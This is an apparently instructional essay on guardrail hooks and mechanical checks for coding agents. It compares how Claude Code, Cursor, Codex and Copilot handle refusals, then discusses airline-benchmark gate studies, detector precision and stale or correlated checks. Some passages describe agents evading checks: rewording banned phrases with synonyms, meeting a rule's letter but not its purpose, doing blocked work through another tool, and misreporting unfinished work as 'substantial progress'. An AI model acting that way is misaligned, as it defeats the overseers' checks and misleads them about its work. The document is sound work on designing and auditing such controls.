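| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex (May 2026) | Copilot in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a script refuses | Exit code 2 or a "deny" reply | Exit code 2 or a "deny" reply | Exit code 2 or a "deny" reply | A "deny" reply |
| The reply is unusable | The call goes ahead | The call goes ahead | The call goes ahead | Copilot ignores the reply |
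| The script asks for a person's approval | The user gets a prompt | Not enforced by the general tool hook | The call goes ahead | Copilot refuses the call |
| Default time limit | 10 minutes | Depends on the platform | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |

A script written for one agent can therefore behave differently in another. If a team uses a script to require a person's approval for every database deletion, Claude Code would prompt for approval, Copilot's cloud service would refuse the deletion, and the May version of Codex would carry it out without approval.

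OpenAI calls its `PreToolUse` hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. In May, the hook caught only simple shell commands. *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026) describes new kinds of hook and a session-end event that OpenAI has added since then, so other details may have changed too.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

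When a check itself breaks, it fails open if the action still goes ahead and fails closed if the action is refused. Agentic Software Engineering warns that hooks fail open, so they are not really suitable for enforcing mandatory policies.

By default, if a script that runs before a tool call crashes, exceeds its time limit or returns an invalid reply, Claude Code and Cursor normally let the call go ahead. There are exceptions; for example, Claude Code may block the call when a script fails on a Windows machine without Git Bash. Both products now also have a setting to fail closed, which blocks the call when the script fails (`onFailure: "block"` in Claude Code and `failClosed: true` in Cursor).

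The guide also says hooks are not deterministic. A script that doesn't use a language model will normally return the same verdict for the same input, but a crash or timeout can prevent the verdict from taking effect.

Whether a script fails can depend on the command it should block. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user's script tried to refuse `git push` by returning a message that contained the command. When the resulting output was invalid, Cursor ran the command. A reply agreed that letting a command run when the check fails "is the wrong default" for security checks.

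A check set to fail closed can still miss violations. If `jq` is missing from a developer's machine, the pnpm script above gets an empty command, finds no `npm` in it and exits with code 0. Claude Code treats this as success, so `onFailure: "block"` has no effect. Adding `|| exit 2` to the line with `jq` would fix this. If the script never starts, none of its settings can help. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a Cursor user on Windows reports that the agent read forbidden files although all the relevant hooks had `failClosed` switched on, because Cursor didn't run any of them.

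Codex skips a new or changed hook definition until the user has reviewed it. If a developer points a hook at a different script, for example, the check does not run until someone approves the new definition.

Failing closed has a drawback too. Another user's report, *Agent Shell hard-locks*, describes an internal Cursor error that prevented hook scripts from starting. Because the user's hook was set to fail closed, the agent couldn't run any shell commands until Cursor recovered.

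Failing open is often reasonable when failures are random. Suppose a script fails on one call in 1,000, and one call in 100 breaks the rule. Per 100,000 calls, failing open lets one violation through, while failing closed refuses about 99 permitted calls. But a mistyped file path makes the script fail every time. If the check fails closed, the developer notices within minutes because the agent can't run anything. If it fails open, the only sign may be an error notice that nobody reads, and the web shop could go months without a working check.

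### Four gates for an airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested how gates affect an agent's task success as well as its compliance. It used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools accept changes that the written policy forbids. For instance, the cancellation tool may check only that a booking exists. If the agent cancels a ticket against policy, the tool reports success.

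Without gates, 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. This figure does not measure how many failures came from broken rules, because an agent that booked the wrong flight would also fail silently, and no gate for cancellations would catch that.

The gates are short Python programs that run before a tool call. Each one reads the proposed call and the current database, then either allows the call or refuses it and returns a reason. They use no language model and have no access to the benchmark's answers. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead.

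Reddy and colleagues checked the refusals across their runs against the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a refusal as correct if the reference solution also avoided the refused change.

| Gate | What it refuses | Refusals | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 100% |
| Read first | Changing a record the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 78% |
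| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags or removing them against the policy | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. The audit may slightly overstate how often the others were right, because a reference solution can omit a change that the policy allows.

The agents attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. Reddy and colleagues then repeated the gpt-4o-mini test with 15 new attempts per task, but did not repeat the gpt-5.2 test. A gate "fires" when it refuses a call.

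| | Success without gates | Success with gates | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, all 50 tasks | 29.6% | 42.0% | +12.4 |
| – 26 tasks where a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 |
| – 24 tasks where none fired | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 30.8% | 43.1% | +12.3 |
| gpt-5.2, all 50 tasks | 61.2% | 71.6% | +10.4 |
| – 18 tasks where a gate fired | 33.3% | 66.7% | +33.3 |
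| – 32 tasks where none fired | 76.9% | 74.4% | −2.5 |

The gates also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent. The share of tasks in which it succeeded on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

### Where the gain came from

A gate can only help in a run where it fires. Reddy and colleagues therefore break the gain down as

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} \approx p_{\text{fire}} \times \Delta_{\text{fire}}$$

where *p*<sub>fire</sub> is the share of tasks in which a gate fired and Δ<sub>fire</sub> is the average gain on those tasks. For gpt-4o-mini, this gives 26/50 × 19.2, or about 10 points. The other 2.4 points come from tasks where no gate fired, so they are probably chance. For gpt-5.2, the formula gives 12 points, and a slight decline on the other tasks reduces the total to 10.4.

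The breakdown also shows why the result won't carry over unchanged to other tasks. The gates raised success by 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they tempt agents into violations, but they would have no effect on tasks where agents never attempt a forbidden change.

Reddy and colleagues checked this with two negative controls, tests where the gates shouldn't help. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already refuse many forbidden changes and report an error. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them. That difference could be chance, although a bug in one gate also blocked some corrected calls. The other control used BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark where bad calls usually produce errors. The gate never fired in 200 entries, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

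The benefit of a gate is especially clear in a task where a customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With gates, the agents handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The gate checks the booking itself, so the false information doesn't affect it. In another task, the gate fired repeatedly, but gpt-4o-mini kept making forbidden calls and failed all five attempts.

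Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all the gain to the cancellation gate, which made more than half of all refusals and no errors. That record makes it the obvious candidate, but their direct evidence is weak. When they removed one gate at a time from a set of five, success fell by only 2 points without the cancellation gate and rose by 4 without the passenger gate, which also made no errors. Differences this small could easily be noise.

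The study has other gaps. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on one set of tasks, without a fresh set to confirm the result. They also didn't test whether repeating the four rules forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much. Repetition probably wouldn't help with the customer who told a false story, but it might help an agent that merely overlooked a rule. Part of the benefit may also come from the explanation the gate returns rather than from the refusal itself. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of ActPlane, agents corrected their course far more often when the message explained the rule.

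### Choosing a response

Refusing the call is only one possible response to a violation. Whether it is the right one depends on how easily the team can undo the action and on how often the check is wrong. If *p* is the check's precision, *H* the harm from letting a violation through and *C* the cost of refusing a permitted action, refusal is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)C.$$

The baggage gate made 20 wrong refusals for every correct one, so it is worth having only if a wrong baggage change does at least 20 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That is unlikely when an employee can correct the booking in a minute. The cancellation gate made no wrong refusals in the audit, so it would be worth having even if a forbidden cancellation did little harm.

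The table gives a reasonable default for each combination.

| | Precise check | Imprecise check |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo | Refuse the action | Hold the action and ask a person |
| Easy to undo | Return the evidence and let the agent repair it, or roll back | Warn |

When a check finds the forbidden import, it can send the agent the file name, the line and the rule, and the agent can usually fix the import in the same session. ContextCov works this way. Anthropic advises phrasing information added to Claude's context as a fact, such as "This repo uses `bun test`", because Claude may treat text that looks like a system command as a planted instruction and show it to the user instead of acting on it.

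Repair attempts need a limit, because an agent that never fixes the violation could otherwise loop forever. Claude Code overrides a `Stop` hook that has blocked eight times in a row without progress, and Cursor allows five automatic follow-up messages per script by default. Once the limit is reached, the agent can finish with the violation still in place. A team that can't accept this needs a later check that blocks the merge.

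After a violation, a program can roll back the agent's changes. Version control makes it easy to restore files, but restoring all of them also discards the agent's good work. Restoring the web shop's whole database would be worse, because it would delete orders that customers placed during the session. The program would have to restore only the rows the agent changed. Some actions can't be fully reversed. A company can refund a mistaken charge, for example, but the customer has still seen it.

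**Asking a person** makes sense when an action is hard to undo and the check is often wrong, such as when an agent is about to send an email that might contain personal data. This works only if the harness waits for the answer. A reply to *beforeShellExecution returns permission*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, confirmed that Cursor ignored requests for approval before shell commands and enforced only refusals. Cursor may have fixed this since. If an agent works overnight, the request either waits until morning or is treated as a refusal.

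A **warning** lets the work continue and leaves a note for the user or in a log. It suits a rough check for a minor rule, such as one that flags postage changes made without a documentation update. Warnings are also a good way to start any new check. After a few weeks, the team can read them, work out the check's precision and decide whether it is good enough to block actions.

### Will better models make gates unnecessary?

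Reddy and colleagues' results partly support the argument that gates will have nothing to refuse if future models follow every rule. Gates fired in 83 of gpt-4o-mini's 250 trials, but in only 43 of gpt-5.2's. That is still 17% of trials, even though gpt-5.2 succeeded twice as often as gpt-4o-mini without gates.

Not all 43 trials contain an attempted violation, since about one in five of the audited refusals by these four gates was wrong. The paper doesn't report precision for gpt-5.2 separately, but success doubled on the tasks where gates fired, which would be surprising if most refusals had been mistakes.

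The stronger model also seems to have made better use of each refusal. On the tasks where gates fired, gpt-5.2 gained 30 successes from 43 trials with a refusal, while gpt-4o-mini gained 25 from 83. The comparison is rough and the test was not repeated, but a more capable model is plausibly better at finding a permitted alternative. Refusals may therefore become both rarer and more useful as models improve.

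OpenAI released both models some time ago, gpt-4o-mini in 2024 and gpt-5.2 in December 2025, and has released several stronger ones since. Newer models still broke many rules in Truong and colleagues' benchmark, and gates occasionally blocked agents in Dhuri's experiment. These tests used different tasks and rules, so we can't tell from them how much the airline gates would help a current model.

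Better models weaken the case for imprecise gates, because a gate's precision falls as violations become rarer. Suppose a gate catches every forbidden cancellation but also refuses 1% of permitted ones. If 100 of an agent's 1,000 attempted cancellations are forbidden, 92% of the gate's refusals are correct. If a better agent attempts only five forbidden cancellations in 1,000, 33% are correct. A team should therefore audit its gates again whenever it changes models.

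Running an exact gate takes little more than a database lookup, so there is no hurry to remove one that never fires. Where a team controls the tool, Reddy and colleagues suggest building the rule into it, as is already done in the retail tools.

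## How checks fail, and how much the two layers catch together

The two layers are a written rule, which prevents some violations, and a mechanical check, which catches some of the rest. The number of violations that get past both depends on how often each layer fails and whether they fail in the same runs.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the web shop's agents break a rule in 30% of their runs, even though the rule is in `AGENTS.md`. The violation can take several forms. The check covers forms that account for 80% of violations, and it reports 90% of the violations in those forms. When it reports one, the agent repairs it 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, this gives:

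| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent breaks the rule | 300 |
| The check covers this form of violation | 240 |
| The check reports the violation | 216 |
| The agent repairs it | 194 |

The check misses 84 violations, so 8.4% of runs contain a violation that nobody has detected. The agent also fails to repair 22 of the reported ones. In total, 10.6% of runs end in violation, compared with 30% without the check:

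$$0.30 \times (1 - 0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.90) \approx 0.106$$

Of the 84 missed violations, 60 take a form the check doesn't cover. The developer therefore gains more by covering more forms than by perfecting the existing check. If the check reported every violation in the forms it covers, 6% of runs would still contain an undetected violation, compared with 3% if it covered every form and kept its 90% detection rate.

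Real systems may do worse than the invented check, which removes 65% of the replies with a violation. In Zhou and colleagues' ClawArena test of TellOnce, adding checks and repairs to the written rules removed between 19% and 30% of such replies, depending on the model. The comparison is loose because TellOnce leaves some rules unchecked and uses a language model for most of its checks.

### When violations are rare

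Suppose the same hypothetical check also wrongly flags 5% of the runs in which the agent follows the rule. Its precision depends heavily on how often agents break the rule, as with VIGIL and the airline gates.

| Runs that break the rule | Correct reports per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 216 | 35 | 86% |
| 1% | 7 | 50 | 13% |

The check works equally well in both rows, with a recall of 72%. Only the mix of runs has changed. In general,

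$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,v}{r\,v + f\,(1-v)}$$

where *r* is the recall, *v* the share of runs that break the rule, and *f* the share of clean runs that raise a false alarm.

People often judge a detector by its recall and false-alarm rate alone, overlooking that its precision also depends on how common the thing it detects is. This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy. To avoid it, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that its detector of failed agent runs had a precision of 97 to 99% on test data in which 87% of the runs had failed. At one setting, with a recall of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the expected precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did.

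For automatic blocking, the number of wrong refusals per correct one matters most. At a 30% violation rate, the invented check would block about one permitted run for every six violations it blocked. At 1%, it would block about seven permitted runs for every violation it blocked, so blocking would make sense only if a violation did at least seven times as much harm as a wrong refusal. To reach 90% precision at the 1% rate, the check could block at most about one in 1,200 permitted runs.

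An exact check, such as one that looks for calls to npm, can do this, but an approximate one usually can't. *Structural Baselines* suggests setting a detector's threshold by the number of alerts people can handle.

False alarms also add up across checks. If 20 checks each independently flag 5% of clean runs, 64% of clean runs will get at least one false alarm.

### Wrong, outdated and silent checks

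A check can consistently apply the wrong reading of a rule. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a system that checks the information one agent passes to the next against a list of requirements. One check, meant to confirm that agents had filled in the necessary information, treated correct answers such as "no declared allergies" as missing. Another compared the zero payout on correctly denied insurance claims with the amount due on a valid claim.

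Models often make such mistakes when they write tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, four models wrote test suites from a program's specification, and a correct program written by a person passed only 30 to 56% of them, depending on the model. Up to a quarter of the suites didn't run, but that can't explain most of the rejections.

A check can also become wrong when the rule changes. Suppose the web shop switches from pnpm to bun and updates `AGENTS.md` but not the gate. The gate will block every `bun install`, and somebody will notice on the first day. If the team instead extends the import rule to a new checkout folder, the old check won't cover that folder, and nothing will alert the team to the gap.

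Such changes are common. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examined 2,303 instruction files and found that developers keep revising them, much like configuration files. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an analysis of 356 projects, 23% of which had instruction files that referred to outdated parts of the code. Neither study measured how often checks go out of date, but checks depend on the same folder names and commands as instruction files.

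A small program can catch some of this. *Codified Context* (2026) describes one that warns the agent at the start of a session if source files have changed but the matching specification hasn't. A team could do something similar for checks by storing each rule's sentence next to its check, as ContextCov does, and getting a warning whenever that sentence no longer matches the one in `AGENTS.md`.

Other checks never run. In *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure*, a developer describes a set of programs that scan agents' work for certain phrases. The developer has switched off the scan of commit messages because of a bug, so that scan reports no violations, just as it would if every message were fine. Elina lists several possible reasons for a check's silence:

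- the situation it tests for never arose,
- an earlier check had already stopped the work,
- the agent corrected its own mistake,
- the check looked at the wrong information,
- the work was fine.

A team that records only passes and failures can't tell these cases apart, and vacuous passes have the same effect. A team can also make the reverse mistake and blame the agent when the check couldn't run. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, avoids this by raising an error when a task refers to a rule its grader doesn't recognise. TellOnce returns "unknown" when it lacks evidence, and doesn't count this as compliance.

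### Violations that disappear in an average

If the grade is the share of rules kept, an agent that keeps 19 of 20 scores 95%, even if the one it broke was "never delete customer records". CXBench therefore passes an agent on the fixed-rule part of the grade only if it kept every rule that applied, and it lists any rules the agent broke.

Averages can also hide a bad check. Overall, 80% of the refusals by Reddy and colleagues' four airline gates were correct, but only 5% of the baggage gate's refusals were.

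In Elina's study, the original scoring for three of the six workflows gave full marks whenever Maat stopped the work early, even if nothing was wrong, so false alarms could raise the overall score. For a simulated hospital's triage, the published result was a 12.4% improvement over agents working without Maat. When Elina counted every stop without a verified cause as failed work, the result became a 60.8% decline. The second method is deliberately harsh, but the first figure clearly overstated the benefit.

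### Keeping the wording but not the rule

*ZORO* (2026) describes an agent that followed a rule's wording but missed its purpose. The rule said that the screen must show changes "without requiring a hard refresh", and the agent made the program reload the whole page automatically. Users didn't have to refresh, but a reload can lose their place on the page, which the rule was meant to prevent. This solution would pass a check that only looked for the new information on the screen.

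The developer in *Prompt discipline* had a similar problem with the language of coding agents, which often used phrases such as "for now" and "minimal diff" to present unfinished work as a sensible decision. According to the developer, an agent told to avoid these phrases switches to synonyms such as "in the interim" and "keep changes minimal", and still takes the easier path.

The developer enforces the list of phrases with programs outside the model, and claims that an enforced list doesn't need to be complete. This is hard to accept, because a program that matches words misses any synonym that isn't on its list. The developer also admits that new phrases appear faster than any list can keep up with, and that the programs flag legitimate uses. The developer calls the word match a "deliberately overinclusive proxy" for a judgment that a person still has to make. The account doesn't include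 figures on how many of the programs' reports were correct.

An agent can evade a check without intending to. If it learns that a phrase isn't allowed, rewording the phrase is the smallest change that satisfies the check. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A better check looks at the work itself. In one round, three of the developer's agents reported that they had stalled "with substantial progress". One had written 2,700 lines of code, but a comparison with the original request showed that several requested parts were missing, including a test file. A program can compare a list of requested files with the files that exist, and the agent's choice of words makes no difference to the result. (An empty file would still pass, so the program should also run the tests.)

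In the invented example, the 10.6% figure is correct only if every successful repair removes the violation. If a quarter of the 194 repairs passed the check without removing the violation, 15.4% of runs would end in violation.

### Errors with the same cause

The example also assumes that the check misses 28% of violations, whatever caused them. This is reasonable if the agent lost the rule in a summary, because that doesn't affect a separate program. It is wrong if the same misunderstanding affects both the agent and the check.

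Suppose the web shop's team means "the full test suite" to include the browser tests, but a model takes it to mean only `pnpm test`. If that model does the work and writes the check, the agent will skip the browser tests and the check will pass every commit. If half of the 300 violations in the example came from a shared misreading like this, the check would miss all 150 of them, plus 42 of the other 150. Undetected violations would rise from 8.4% to 19.2% of runs.

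A second check is subject to the same limit. If two checks each miss 28% of violations, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

where *m* is 0.28 and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With no correlation, both miss 7.8%. With perfect correlation they miss the same violations, so the second check adds nothing and the figure stays at 28%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about agents and reviewers built on the same family of models.

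Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 between model judges. At that correlation, both checks would miss about 12%. Using models from different companies may not lower the correlation much, since in their data judges from different providers had errors about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that a judge model overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company or family, by accepting wrong answers it agreed with.

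Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's code affects the tests it writes. They collected faulty programs from five models and had each model write tests for its own programs. Tests written in the same conversation as the code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model saw only the task description in a new conversation. Showing the code in a new conversation also reduced detection, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help.

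The tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less than tests by models that had seen the code, but they detected it more often. This suggests that those models often tested the right thing but expected the wrong answer. Even the tests written from the description missed three quarters of the faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to detect.

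In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) found a smaller benefit from writing tests in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. Those tests detected 85% of 46 planted faults, averaged over five runs. Tests from the same model in a new conversation detected 95%. Tests from GPT-5.5 also detected 85%, but the study used only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at writing tests.

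All of Claude's programs in this experiment were correct, but its tests left some behaviour untested. Because Claude hadn't misread the specifications, the experiment shows that a new conversation can fill gaps in the tests, but not that it can correct a misunderstanding. In the web shop, the surest way to prevent a misunderstanding is for a person to decide what "full test suite" means before anybody writes the check.

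### Auditing a check

A developer can audit a check by running it on cases with known answers. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) does this for Suricata, a program that detects attacks in network traffic. RuleAutoPilot accepts a new detection rule only if Suricata can load it and it fires on recorded malicious traffic but not on recorded harmless traffic. Some rules work in pairs, where the first only sets a marker and the second raises an alert if it finds the marker. RuleAutoPilot tests these together, because the first would seem broken on its own. The web shop's "tests passed" flag and its commit check also need to be tested together.

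For the test rule, the cases could look like this:

| Recorded session | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The full suite passes, then the agent commits | No report |
| The full suite passes, the agent edits the code and commits | Report |
| Three of 400 tests pass, then the agent commits | Report |
| The agent corrects a typo in the documentation and commits | The team has to decide |
| The record of test runs is missing | Unknown |

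A program can repeat these cases whenever somebody changes the rule, the check or the harness.

Testing a check on planted violations tends to overestimate its recall, because the developer plants only the kinds of violation they think of. Someone should also read a random sample of unflagged sessions. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if 60 sessions turn out to have no violations, about 5% of all unflagged sessions could still contain one.

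To measure precision, someone has to read each check's reports separately. Elina, who works at the company that makes Maat, read all 94 cases in which Maat had stopped the work. It had stopped a planted error in 45 cases and an unplanted one in 13. One stop was a legitimate request for help, and the other 35 (37%) were false alarms, 17 of them from the hospital workflow. When Elina counted false alarms as failed work, agents scored lower with Maat than without it in four of the six workflows. The admission is credible because the company was withdrawing its earlier claim of an improvement in all six.

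The 35 false alarms had four causes, and one of them accounted for 22. An advantage of mechanical checks is that correcting one fault can remove many false alarms. Elina tested the corrections by running the checks again on saved outputs. This takes little compute, but it can't show what the agents would have done next if Maat hadn't stopped them.

The team should also log every override, with the name of the check and the reason. Several overrides of the same check suggest that it is too strict or out of date. The team should log the agent's objections too. In Sion and April's experiment, Claude refused to change a correct program and explained that the failing tests had been "called without their arguments". It was right, because a bug in the researchers' software had caused 282 tests to fail on every program, including the reference version. Somebody should read an objection like this,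 but it shouldn't switch off a check automatically.

### What checks cost

Even a low error rate can cause many false blocks if a single failed test stops the work. Sion and April considered a gate that would release a program only if it passed every test. With the bug, the gate would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs in the main version of the experiment. Without the bug, it would still have blocked eight, although only 0.7% of the separate tester's tests were genuinely wrong. False blocks can also make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise complete. In Reddy and colleagues' test of gpt-5.2, gates improved the overall result, but success fell on three tasks where they fired.

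Every check is a small program that somebody has to update when a folder, a command or the trace format changes, and the phrase list in *Prompt discipline* constantly needs new entries. For a minor rule that agents rarely break, it may take less work to delete the check and correct the occasional violation by hand.

The least visible problem with checks is that they can make developers too confident. In the invented example with a 30% violation rate, the check flags nothing in 749 of 1,000 runs, but 84 of those runs contain a violation, so a clean result lowers the probability of a violation from 30% to 11%. A developer who stops reading the agent's work because the checks pass may let through more violations than they did without the checks, including violations of rules that have no check.

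Sion and April propose a report that lists every requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. It has no overall score, because they know of no tested way to combine such different evidence into one number. In the web shop's report, "Explain your reasoning before making changes" would stay "not verified" even if every mechanical check passed.
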